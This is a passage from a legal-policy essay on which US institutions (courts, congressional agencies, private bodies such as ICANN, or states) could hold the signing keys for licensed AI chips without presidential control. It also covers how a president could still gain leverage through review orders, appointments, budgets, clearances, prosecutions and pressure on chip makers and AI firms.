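If the Federal Reserve controlled the chip update keys, protection from removal could hardly cover its governors' decisions on interest rates but not their decisions about chips, because each governor holds a single office. Dismissing a governor over a chip decision would also remove that governor's vote on interest rates.

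Roberts and Kavanaugh would probably take the chip power away from the Federal Reserve, since both wanted to spare the economy any doubt about the central bank. That would protect monetary policy but leave nobody with clear legal authority over the chips. The president could then press Congress to transfer the power to the Commerce Department. Congress could specify in the statute that the chip power would end before the governors' protection did. But, as with the example board, such a clause would show a president who disliked chip regulation how to get rid of it.

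Even a favourable ruling might come too late to prevent damage to the Federal Reserve. Cook's dispute took ten months to reach a decision, even though it involved only one governor and the government accepted that her protection was constitutional. In a dispute over chips, the government would have strong reason to contest that protection. During the case, investors would not know whether the president could replace the people who set interest rates. Roberts wrote that the Federal Reserve needs "the appearance of independence" as well as actual independence, and it could lose that appearance before any court ruled.

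The new task would also give presidents more grounds for dismissal. Under Cook, misconduct counts for more when it is closely connected with a governor's duties. If those duties included chips, a president could blame a governor for a faulty update or a missed warning about a dangerous model, and use that failure as cause to remove a governor who opposed lower interest rates. A president who cared only about AI would have a new reason to want control of the central bank. The governors might try to protect their monetary independence by yielding to the president on a licence. The Federal Reserve's record in 1971 suggests that a president could get such a concession without dismissing anyone.

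## Bodies outside the executive branch

Slaughter lets the president dismiss people who use executive power. Congress could respond by giving the signing key to judges, to one of its own agencies, to a private corporation or to the states. Any of these would be harder for a president to dismiss than a commissioner. But the Constitution limits what each may do, and most of those limits affect the power a key holder most needs, the power to bind chip owners.

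### Federal judges

The president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them, after which they serve for life. Congress cannot cut their pay, and only impeachment can remove them. By 2025 the Senate had convicted just eight judges.

The obstacle is Article III of the Constitution, which gives courts power only over "cases" and "controversies", meaning real disputes between parties. In 1792 Congress asked the courts to decide which wounded Revolutionary War veterans deserved pensions, and let the Secretary of War and Congress revise the results. Five of the six justices, who also sat in the lower courts at the time, objected in letters to George Washington that the work was not judicial and that no other branch could revise a court's judgment. Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court decided the dispute, known as Hayburn's Case.

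A judge who wrote a quarterly ruleset for chips would be making policy rather than settling a dispute. The objection to letting officials revise judges' decisions would help a chip authority, because if judges were given a decision about chips, the Secretary of Commerce could not overrule them.

The Supreme Court came closest to letting judges write rules in Mistretta v. United States (1989). Congress had created the Sentencing Commission, placed it in the judicial branch and reserved at least three of its seven voting seats for federal judges. Its guidelines bound judges when they sentenced offenders. The Court upheld the commission 8–1, partly because sentencing was already the courts' own work and the guidelines did not regulate what the public may do. A chip ruleset would fall outside the courts' existing work and would regulate the public. The president appoints the commissioners and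 may dismiss them for good cause, though a judge dismissed from the commission remains a judge.

Approving a single order is closer to what judges already do. In Morrison v. Olson, the independent counsel case, the Court repeated that Congress may not give judges administrative work of a nonjudicial kind. But it pointed out that judges have long issued search warrants and reviewed wiretaps, even though only the government is heard. If the example board had to persuade a judge before it let any company's licence lapse, the board would give its reasons, the company would answer, and the judge would apply the standard in the statute. Courts do this routinely, and the requirement would protect companies from the use of the key that most threatens a president's opponents.

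A chip stops when its licence expires, so requiring a judge's signature on every renewal would only add another way to stop it. A court would need a way to keep the chip running when the board refused to renew, such as a second key that could extend an existing licence but not change any rule. Courts already have a similar power over property, since a judge can transfer ownership by judgment when the owner refuses to sign a deed. The second key would also make the court less dependent on the executive branch than usual, because the marshals who normally enforce a federal court's orders work for the Attorney General.

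Judges might even review a whole ruleset, if someone else wrote it. Congress set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve secret surveillance of individual targets, and the chief justice selects its 11 judges from the district courts. In 2008 Congress also assigned the court a yearly review of the general procedures for choosing foreign targets. A similar court could check each chip ruleset against the statute before the board signed it.

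A president would probably try to influence such a court through the evidence. Normally only the government appears before the surveillance court, so the judges depend on its account of the facts. Between 1979 and 2012 they rejected about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications. That figure overstates their compliance, because the court's presiding judge reported in 2013 that about a quarter of applications in a recent three-month period had changed substantially during review. Even so, a chip company should have a lawyer present who is cleared to see any classified evidence.

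Congress could also let judges choose the custodian of the key, since the Constitution allows "Courts of Law" to appoint inferior officers. The custodian would also need protection from removal. In July 2025 the federal judges in New Jersey appointed Desiree Grace as the state's chief federal prosecutor, and the Attorney General dismissed her the same day. Even with that protection, the custodian, as an inferior officer, would still have to take orders from a superior.

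### Specialist courts outside Article III

Slaughter left open whether Congress may protect judges of specialist courts outside Article III from removal. The president appoints judges to 15-year terms on both the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. The president may dismiss a Tax Court judge for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but only a federal appeals court can remove a judge of the Court of Federal Claims. A chip tribunal would be safer under the second rule, if that rule is constitutional.

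The Supreme Court noted the Solicitor General's concession that these courts pose a "different set of questions", but the answers are far from certain. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington upheld the president's power to dismiss Tax Court judges and placed that court in the executive branch. Congress responded in 2015 with a statute declaring the Tax Court independent of the executive branch. Such a declaration may matter little to justices who look at what an official does.

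Even if the exception survives, such a tribunal could hear appeals but not write the rules, just as the Treasury, not the Tax Court, writes tax regulations. A specialist chip court could build up technical knowledge that ordinary judges lack, which would help when a company and the board disagree about what a training run did. A president could still shape the court by appointing judges when 15-year terms expire.

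### Agencies that answer to Congress

Congress has its own agencies, such as the Library of Congress and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. The Supreme Court has barred these agencies from carrying out laws.

A 1985 statute set yearly limits on the federal deficit. If the government was about to exceed one, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, determined the necessary cuts and the president had to order them. Congress could remove the comptroller general by joint resolution, for reasons such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. In Bowsher v. Synar (1986), the Court struck down the arrangement 7–2 because Congress may not let someone it can remove carry out a law.

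The Court rejected the defenders' argument that the comptroller general's task was mechanical, saying it required judgment about what the statute meant. Choosing the rules for AI chips would require far more judgment. Having the Commerce Department sign whatever a congressional agency decided would not help, because the president was likewise supposed to sign whatever the comptroller general had worked out, and that did not save the statute.

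Congress cannot keep a veto either. When it transferred Washington's two airports to a regional authority, it required a review board of nine members of Congress that could block the authority's main decisions. The Supreme Court struck down the board in 1991, reasoning that if the veto was executive power, Congress's agents could not use it, and if it was legislative power, Congress had to use it by passing a law. If a congressional agency held a second signing key that every update required, it would have the same kind of veto.

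Congress's agencies may still investigate and report, but a president has some influence over them too. The comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is better protected than most. *The changing of GAO's guard*, by the Washington watchdog group CREW, explains that congressional leaders recommend at least three candidates, the president nominates one and the Senate confirms. Only Congress can then remove the comptroller general, and the president cannot use the usual vacancies statute to appoint an acting one. When the last term ended in December 2025, the outgoing comptroller general chose a temporary successor from within the agency, according to GAO's *Acting Comptroller General of the United States*.

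On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, for the next 15-year term as comptroller general. The comptroller general can sue an administration that illegally withholds money Congress has appropriated. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that GAO has repeatedly found that the administration broke the law on withholding funds but has not sued. *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say* (Heckman, 2026) quotes a Senate committee aide as saying that the choice bypassed the bipartisan selection process. A committee has since approved Ueland, but *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, is keeping the nomination out of a group vote.

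If the Senate confirms Ueland, a later Congress would find it hard to undo the appointment. A joint resolution needs either the signature of the president, who chose him, or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Strong protection from removal therefore protects a loyalist as well as an independent official. The danger is greatest when a single person has the job, because the president then needs only one vacancy to install a loyalist.

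### The Register of Copyrights

The dispute over Shira Perlmutter tests whether a president can dismiss an official of a congressional agency. Perlmutter is the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress. The president appoints the Librarian of Congress with the Senate's consent, and the Librarian appoints the Register.

Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, on 8 May 2025. The next day Perlmutter released a draft report concluding that some uses of copyrighted works to train AI would probably need a licence. On 10 May the White House told Perlmutter by email that she was dismissed. Trump then named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian.

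In *Perlmutter v. Blanche* (2025), two of three D.C. Circuit judges ordered the government to let Shira Perlmutter keep working as Register of Copyrights during her case. They thought that only a lawful Librarian of Congress could dismiss her. They also thought that Todd Blanche, the president's choice for acting Librarian, was probably not one, because the Senate had not confirmed him and the vacancies statute covers only executive agencies. They compared her dismissal to a president "trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk".

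The judges also disagreed about what kind of power she has. The majority thought it was probably not "substantial" executive power, because her main job is to advise Congress. Judge Walker, dissenting, pointed out that she also registers copyrights, makes rules and helps oversee the judges who set royalty rates. The Solicitor General's *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (2025) likewise called her an executive officer.

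The Supreme Court refused to suspend the order on 30 June 2026, the day after Slaughter. Its two-sentence decision left open whether the president can remove Library officials, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). The Congressional Research Service quotes the Court as saying it was not ruling on the merits. Perlmutter has kept her post during the appeal. Written arguments were due to finish on 30 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perlmutter v. Blanche*. The government told the appeals court that Lisa Cook's victory does not entitle Perlmutter to stay in office, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

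Perlmutter's staff may have helped her as much as the judges did. She told the trial court that, to her knowledge, nobody at the Library had recognised Blanche as its head, and she was still running the Copyright Office before any court had ruled in her favour. A custodian of the update keys would be much harder to displace if colleagues ignored an unlawful replacement in the same way.

But the majority's legal argument would not protect a chip board. The D.C. Circuit majority said in a footnote that the Copyright Royalty Board, also inside the Library, belongs to the executive branch. That board makes regulations, applies the statute to the parties concerned, and sets rates case by case. The example board would likewise make rules and decide licences case by case, so it would still be executive if it were placed in the Library.

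A bill in Congress would divide the Library along the same line. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* would let the leaders of both parties in both chambers appoint the Librarian by majority vote and dismiss the Librarian the same way at any time. Because two of the four leaders always come from each party, any decision would need support from both, which would make it very hard for a president to take control of the office.

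The same bill would remove the Copyright Office from the Librarian's control. *Big Changes for the Library of Congress and Government Publishing Office*, in the newsletter First Branch Forecast, explains that the president would appoint the Register from outside the Library's chain of command and could dismiss them. Supporters of the split say that much of the office's work is executive in nature, according to Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026). Congress would keep control of the researchers who advise it but give the president authority over the Register, who has regulatory duties. The House passed the bill in June, but the Senate had not taken it up by late that month, according to Robertson's *US House approves standalone copyright office; Senate future unclear* (2026).

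### Private corporations

Congress could charter a private corporation to hold the key, and the president would neither appoint nor dismiss its directors. Under Slaughter, a chartered body need not have executive power. The corporation could test chips and publish recommended rules without much legal difficulty, as long as owners were free to ignore the rules.

Making the rules compulsory would raise the problem of private delegation, the grant of public power to private parties. A 1935 statute let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the people making the rules could have interests opposed to those of their competitors. A chip corporation run by the largest AI companies would be open to the same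 objection. Appointing directors with no stake in the industry would make the corporation fairer, but private citizens would still be issuing binding orders.

The Court has allowed private bodies to help a government agency that remains in charge. FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025) concerned a fund that telecommunications companies must pay into to subsidise phone and internet service. Every quarter a private company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the companies' contribution rate. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the rate takes effect. The Court upheld this arrangement 6–3 because the private company only advises and the FCC can revise its figures.

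The example board's quarterly updates could work the same way. A private body would draft each ruleset, and an agency would approve it, perhaps by silence. But the agency would need the power to reject or change the draft, and the president could dismiss the agency's heads for failing to do so.

Litigation over the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision, suggests that private regulators may also have to wait for government review before their most severe penalties take effect. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business, and a later review might have come too late. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. A private chip corporation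 would be in much the same position as FINRA if it refused to renew a company's licence and let it lapse before any agency had reviewed the refusal.

Congress also cannot make a body private just by calling it that. Amtrak's statute says the passenger railway is not a government agency. A 2008 law let Amtrak help write punctuality standards that affect the freight railways whose tracks it uses. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose, partly because the president appoints most of its directors. The appeals court then ruled in 2016 that a self-interested company could not have regulatory power over its competitors. In 2018 it allowed the arrangement to continue after striking a clause under which an arbitrator could have imposed Amtrak's standards without a government agency's consent. A chip corporation run by presidential appointees would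 again raise the problem of whether the president could remove them, and one run by private directors would need a government agency to supervise it.

### ICANN and voluntary rules

These limits don't apply to a private body if no law requires anyone to obey it. The best working example is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. Since 2010 it has managed a signing key at the top of the domain system, which computers use to check that the address they receive for a website is genuine. ICANN uses the key about every three months to authorise the next quarter's signatures, which is the same timetable as the example board's.

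ICANN used to work under a contract with the Commerce Department, which approved each change to the master list of top-level domains such as ".com". The contract expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge in Texas refused four states' request to stop it from expiring. The president does not appoint ICANN's directors. Internet organisations and a nominating committee choose most of them, and groups representing internet users, companies and governments can remove them.

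ICANN has refused at least one important political demand. On 28 February 2022 Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's top-level domains, and ICANN replied two days later that it had to remain neutral and that its role was not to stop the internet from working. But Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN, so the refusal is weak evidence of how its directors would respond to an American president.

American officials have more influence. In 2020 ICANN was deciding whether to approve the sale of the organisation that runs the ".org" domain to a private-equity firm. California's attorney general, who supervises the state's charities and non-profits, wrote to ICANN urging it to refuse, and about two weeks later it did. The sale had many other opponents, so the letter may not have been decisive. But it shows that a government can put pressure on a private key holder without a seat on its board, and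 a president could use federal tax, sanctions and criminal law in the same way.

ICANN's key also works only because network operators choose to trust it. If ICANN misused the key, operators could set their computers to trust a different one. A chip owner could not do this if the manufacturer had fixed the public key in the hardware. Operators have little reason to switch, because everyone benefits from a shared list of addresses. An AI company would gain much less from a chip that restricts the company's own training runs, and would buy an unrestricted one if it could.

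The main chip makers could agree to sell only chips controlled by a private corporation's key. This would bind buyers through the market without Congress delegating power, though competition law might prevent such an agreement. The president could also pressure a few large companies instead of a board. If Congress required the chip makers to take part, buyers could again raise the Carter Coal objection.

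### States

A state commission has an advantage over every other candidate, because it could write binding rules and the president could not dismiss its members. States have general power to regulate businesses in their territory, and Article II concerns only the federal executive. A state could require data centres within its borders to use chips that accept updates signed by a state board. State law would decide whether the governor, the legislature or the voters chose the members.

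However, federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption). Congress can override a state's chip rules by statute, and an agency can do so by regulation if Congress has given it enough authority. A president who controlled the Commerce Department might therefore displace a state board without removing its members. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. A single state's rules would also cover only data centres in that state, and companies could build new ones elsewhere.

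Congress might prefer to make states partners in a national scheme, but it could not force them to join. In Printz v. United States (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not order local sheriffs to run background checks on gun buyers, because the federal government may not commandeer state officials. Under the same rule, the president could not order a state official with a signing key to sign a federal update.

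Justice Antonin Scalia also wrote in Printz that Congress would weaken the president if it could have state officers carry out federal law without presidential control. He was writing about states that had no choice, and many states willingly administer federal pollution laws. But the majority in Slaughter might apply his reasoning to willing states if Congress used them in order to keep the president out.

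The closest precedent may be the council that plans electricity supply in the Pacific Northwest. In 1980, Congress let Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington form it by agreement, and each governor appoints two members. The federal agency that sells power from the region's dams must generally act in line with the council's plan. A federal appeals court upheld the council in 1986, reasoning that its members were not federal officers because the states appointed and paid them.

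A chip council on this model could include states led by each party and require signatures from several of them. The president would then have to win over governors, who have their own voters and sometimes want to be president themselves. However, the electricity council mainly constrains a federal agency, while a chip council would bind private companies throughout the country. The 1986 ruling also came before Printz and Slaughter. If the chip council's authority came from a federal statute, the current Court would probably see its updates as executing federal law.

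### Whether any candidate escapes the dilemma

Drafters will find it hard to give a federal body the power to bind chip owners without exposing it to the president's removal power, because a body that can bind them tends to count as executive.

| Key holder | Can the president dismiss its members? | Can it write binding rules for chip owners? | A president's likeliest way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article III court | No | No, but it can decide individual cases | Control of the evidence |
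| Specialist court | Undecided | Probably not | Appointments |
| Congressional agency | Not the comptroller general; disputed for the Register | No | Appointments |
| Private corporation | No, if its directors are private | Only under an agency's control | The supervising agency |
| State board | No | Yes, within the state | Preemption |

Under constitutional law, state boards avoid the dilemma, but only as long as Congress and federal agencies don't override them. They would be most useful where a president could not get a preemption bill through Congress and no existing statute let a federal agency override them.

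Courts could keep decisions about individual licences outside presidential control. If a company could not lose its licence without a judge's approval, and the court could renew the licence itself, a president would have to deceive or replace judges to use the key against that company. A president could still target a company through a general rule, such as a cap on a technique that only that company uses. Judges could strike down a rule that exceeded the statute, but a broadly worded statute would give them few grounds to do so.

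Congress could write the general rules itself. A statute binds private parties without any agency, and the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without trial, limits Congress's ability to single out a company. The signer would then have nothing to decide. Bowsher depended on the comptroller general's use of judgment, so one could at least argue that a court clerk or a congressional employee could sign the exact text Congress enacted.

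This would be a poor way to run quarterly updates. Congress would have to pass four statutes a year, and it could seldom act fast enough to correct a dangerous flaw. If the old rules expired before new ones became law, the president could shut down the country's AI chips with a veto, so the old rules would have to stay in force until Congress replaced them. The signer would have no lawful choice about what to sign, but the chips would still accept any other file signed with the same key.

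## Control without dismissal

Suppose the Supreme Court had ruled the other way in Slaughter, and a president could dismiss the example board's members only for cause. The members would be about as safe in their jobs as Federal Reserve governors. A president who wanted the signing key would have to pressure the members, their staff, their budget or the companies around them. Some methods might make the board sign against its will. Others could only keep it from signing, but that is enough to hurt a company whose operating licence is about to expire.

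### White House review

On 18 February 2025 Trump signed an executive order that put independent agencies under a White House review that had covered only ordinary executive agencies. Independent agencies must now send every significant rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a branch of the president's budget office, before publishing it. The National Law Review lists the FCC, the SEC, the FTC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission among the agencies affected. The order (Federal Register, 2025) also requires each agency to create a White House liaison position and forbids employees to advance any interpretation of the law that contradicts the president's or the Attorney General's. It exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

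The legal basis is Article II. The Justice Department had already argued in 2019 that the president's duty to see the laws faithfully executed extends to independent agencies.

Review could take the whole quarter between the board's updates. A 1993 executive order gives the reviewing office 90 days for each rule, and the budget director can add 30 more. The example board would have to submit each quarterly ruleset at about the time the previous one took effect. A reviewer could delay an unwelcome change by working slowly. But an executive order cannot override a statute, so Congress could protect the board by writing the update dates into law.

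The board would not have to submit a decision on one company's licence, because such a decision is not a rule. But if the Attorney General declared that a critic's company failed the statutory test for a licence, the board's lawyers could not officially disagree.

Protected members could ignore the order, unless a court treated disobedience as neglect of duty. Cook suggests that disagreeing over policy would not be enough, but no court has decided whether openly defying a presidential order would be. The question has hardly come up, because Trump also dismissed many of the people likely to resist. In May 2025, for example, he ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, to rewrite its rules within 18 months, and three weeks later he dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson.

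By 2026 some commissions were following presidential instructions without a formal order. On 27 February Trump wrote on social media that every federal agency must stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the nuclear commission refused the next day to approve a request to use Claude, and the SEC soon told staff to take it off an internal website. Choosing office software matters much less than licensing a company. These commissioners also knew they could be fired, so members protected from removal might have acted differently.

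### Chairs, empty seats and acting officials

The example board needs three votes to approve an update, but a chair chosen by the president might be able to block a licence renewal alone by keeping it off the agenda. If licences lapse unless the board votes to renew them, the company's machines would stop without a vote or a stated reason.

A dispute at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, shows how a chair could delay a majority. In December 2021 a majority of its board voted to ask for public comments on bank mergers. The chair, Jelena McWilliams, whom Trump had appointed in his first term, maintained that only she could put the matter to a vote, and the agency announced that no valid vote had taken place. She resigned within weeks, so the majority won, but a licence could easily lapse in those weeks. A statute could prevent such a delay by letting any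 three members call a vote.

A president can also decline to fill seats as terms end, which might eventually leave the board without a quorum. To prevent this, Congress often lets members stay until a successor arrives. But the appeals court in Washington held in Swan v. Clinton (1996) that the president could dismiss a credit-union regulator who had stayed on after his term, even assuming that the law had protected him during it. A member who stays on after a term ends might therefore be dismissed for defying the president.

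A board is much better protected than a single head against temporary appointments by the president. The general vacancies statute lets a president name acting heads for many agencies but not acting members of an independent commission. In February 2025 Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the next day Vought told the staff to stop supervising companies.

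The Constitution also lets presidents fill vacancies while the Senate is in recess. In 2012 Barack Obama used this power to put three people on the National Labor Relations Board during a three-day break. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled the appointments invalid, but not until June 2014. By then, the example board would have issued nine quarterly updates.

Courts have recently been strict about improvised appointments. *Appeals court upholds block on US Justice Department subpoenas* (Cohen, 2026) reports a 2–1 ruling that John Sarcone was unlawfully serving as the top federal prosecutor in Albany. Sarcone, a Trump ally, had subpoenaed New York's attorney general for records about her lawsuits against the president. The ruling was the third in which an appeals court rejected the administration's way of installing such a prosecutor, and it came a year after Sarcone issued the subpoenas.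 A court can rule on a subpoena before it is enforced, but a chip would accept an update at once, even if one of the three deciding votes came from someone who held the seat unlawfully.

### Money and secrets

The budget office releases money to agencies in instalments called apportionments. The February 2025 order directs it to adjust independent agencies' apportionments to suit the president's priorities, including by forbidding spending on particular activities where the law allows.

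A 1974 statute limits a president's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated, but enforcement is weak. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the financial year that the money would expire before Congress had to answer. The next month the Supreme Court let him keep about $4 billion of it frozen, on the preliminary view that the aid groups that had sued probably could not enforce the 1974 law. If a president withheld a chip board's funding in the same way, the board might run out of money to pay its engineers before a court intervened.

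Fees from chip owners would let the board bypass the budget office, but only while its leaders wanted the money. The consumer bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress, but when Vought took over, he declined the next payment. The example board's statute should make the fees automatic so that a chair could not refuse them.

Security clearances may be a better tool for controlling particular people. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base because he could not get the clearance the job required. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employment board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, since the president controls access to national security secrets as commander in chief. The custodian of the signing key could likewise lose a protected job if denied a required clearance.

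A board member without a clearance would keep the office but could not read classified evidence about a company. The other members would decide without that member's informed objection. Trump has also used clearances against a critic's colleagues. In April 2025 he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had said the 2020 election was secure, and suspended the clearances of people at Krebs's employer, the security company SentinelOne. Krebs left the company a week later.

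Judges sometimes intervene when a president revokes a clearance to punish speech or legal work. In December 2025, a judge ordered the government to restore the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. But a case about one clearance would probably last longer than a three-month update cycle. The board could reduce the problem by relying on unclassified evidence whenever it refused a licence.

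### The investigation of Jerome Powell

The president can dismiss the Attorney General at will and so has great influence over whom prosecutors investigate. In January 2026 the Justice Department served the Federal Reserve with grand jury subpoenas about testimony that Jerome Powell, then its chair, had given Congress on the renovation of its headquarters. Powell said in a video that the allegations were pretexts and that the real cause was the Federal Reserve's refusal to set interest rates as the president wished.

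Chief Judge James Boasberg quashed the subpoenas in an opinion dated 11 March and made public two days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Rejects Subpoenas of Fed in Powell Case; DOJ to Appeal*. He found that their main purpose was to make Powell give in or resign. He wrote that the government had no evidence of "any crime other than displeasing the President", as quoted in CBS News' *Judge quashes subpoenas sent to Federal Reserve*.

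After the ruling, Jeanine Pirro, the prosecutor in charge, promised to continue the investigation, but on 24 April she dropped it and referred the renovation costs to the Federal Reserve's inspector general, as Michigan Public's *Justice Department drops probe into Fed Chair Jerome Powell* (2026) reported. Until then, Senator Thom Tillis had been blocking the confirmation of Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice for the next chair. Axios' *DOJ drops criminal probe into Fed chair Jerome Powell* (2026) describes Pirro's decision as opening the path for Warsh.

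The inspector general criticised the management of the renovation but found no evidence that Powell had committed a crime. Trump asked Attorney General Todd Blanche to look at the findings, and Blanche said on 2 October that he would not reopen the case. Brown (2026), in *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell*, adds that Powell took the unusual step of staying on as a governor when his term as chair ended in May, citing the administration's legal actions. His term as a governor runs until January 2028. The pressure therefore seems to have deprived the president of a vacancy to fill.

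A member of the example board would have less help than Powell had. Tillis could bargain because Trump wanted the Senate to confirm a new chair, but a president content with an empty seat would not need the Senate. Powell was also famous, and he led an institution with its own lawyers and many defenders in finance. A less prominent member with a mortgage and legal bills might resign before anyone complained, and outsiders would then never learn of the investigation.

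Removal protection matters here even though nobody was dismissed. Feldman (2026) explains in *US Courts Are Starting to Call Pretext What It Is* that the subpoenas had an improper purpose because the law protects the Federal Reserve's independence. If the president could dismiss the board's members at will, prosecutors could argue that making them follow his policy was a legitimate aim. An investigation with no evidence of a crime should still fail, but a judge would have one less reason to stop it.

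### Emergency powers and new laws

A president who can't influence the board might try to bypass it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on nearly every country. The U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the act does not authorise tariffs. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the Court treated taxation as a separate power, which belongs to Congress. The ruling leaves the power to block transactions in place, so an AI company with foreign investors or foreign chip suppliers might still be vulnerable.

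The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, is better suited to domestic use. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it a general-purpose tool that administrations of both parties have used to subsidise favoured industries. Trump invoked it for oil production in October 2026 (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). That month, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (Roll Call, 2026) described where some of the act's money had gone.

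In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains how the act lets a president compel companies. A president can require a company to fill government orders first, which is routine. He can also make a company accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are uncertain.

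None of this would force the board to sign anything, because the act is aimed at suppliers. But the allocation power might let a president cut off a critic's computing without the board's signature. If a president could allocate a cloud company's data centres to defence work, a critic who rented computing there would lose it even though every chip remained licensed.

The president might also order a manufacturer to build chips that trust a different signing key. According to Rozenshtein, much depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. Companies may normally refuse an order for an item they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government could argue that a chip storing a different public number is the same product. The manufacturer would answer that it is a different product, because buyers pay for a chip controlled by the board.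 In a comparable dispute in 2016, a magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the government had relied on a much weaker statute.

Such an order would affect only chips made afterwards, because the manufacturer stores the approvers' public keys during assembly. If the country's total computing power doubled every year, chips with the new key would supply half of it after a year. Older chips would be safe only if the manufacturer could not change their firmware on its own. If the design let the manufacturer fix bugs without the board's signature, the manufacturer would in effect have a second signing key.

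New legislation is the most complete way to bypass the board, but also the hardest. Congress could move update authority to the Commerce Department or abolish the board, but either would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Budget bills need only a simple majority, and Republicans used one in July 2025 to cut the consumer bureau's maximum funding nearly in half. Such a bill could not easily transfer a regulatory power, but a president's party could use one to cut a chip board's funding so far that the board still held the update key but had no staff.

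### Leverage over suppliers

The government can put pressure on a manufacturer without a formal order. In April 2025 it told Nvidia it needed licences to sell China the H20, a chip designed to satisfy earlier export rules. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in return for licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip if the government received a 25% share.

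The legal basis was doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. But the companies best placed to sue were the ones that had agreed to pay, and they stood to lose a large market if they won. That August, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation to put the 15% share into effect. A president could use export licences in the same way to bargain for a different key.

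Anthropic's case shows what can happen to a company that refuses. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic would not permit its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first treated Anthropic as a security risk and the second as an essential supplier.

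Anthropic held out, and Trump announced the government-wide ban about an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then ordered military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. He also designated the company under two statutes. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation and blocked both the ban and the order to contractors, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted that overly restricted AI models might shut down during military operations. In October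 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

The government's argument would be stronger against a chip maker. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, whereas a flexHEG chip stops working when nobody renews its permission. A Defense Secretary could tell a court that the armed forces could not depend on chips that a civilian board might disable, and could demand that the manufacturer supply chips that use a different key. Congress could address the legitimate part of this concern by exempting military chips, but a president who had exempt chips and controlled everyone else's would have the dangerous advantage that Aarne and Petrie describe.

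Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth only had to make a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, whether or not he could win in court. Several of Anthropic's competitors had reportedly accepted the department's terms already. The public knows about the ultimatum because Anthropic resisted it. If a chip maker agreed to a similar demand in private, there would be no lawsuit to make it public.

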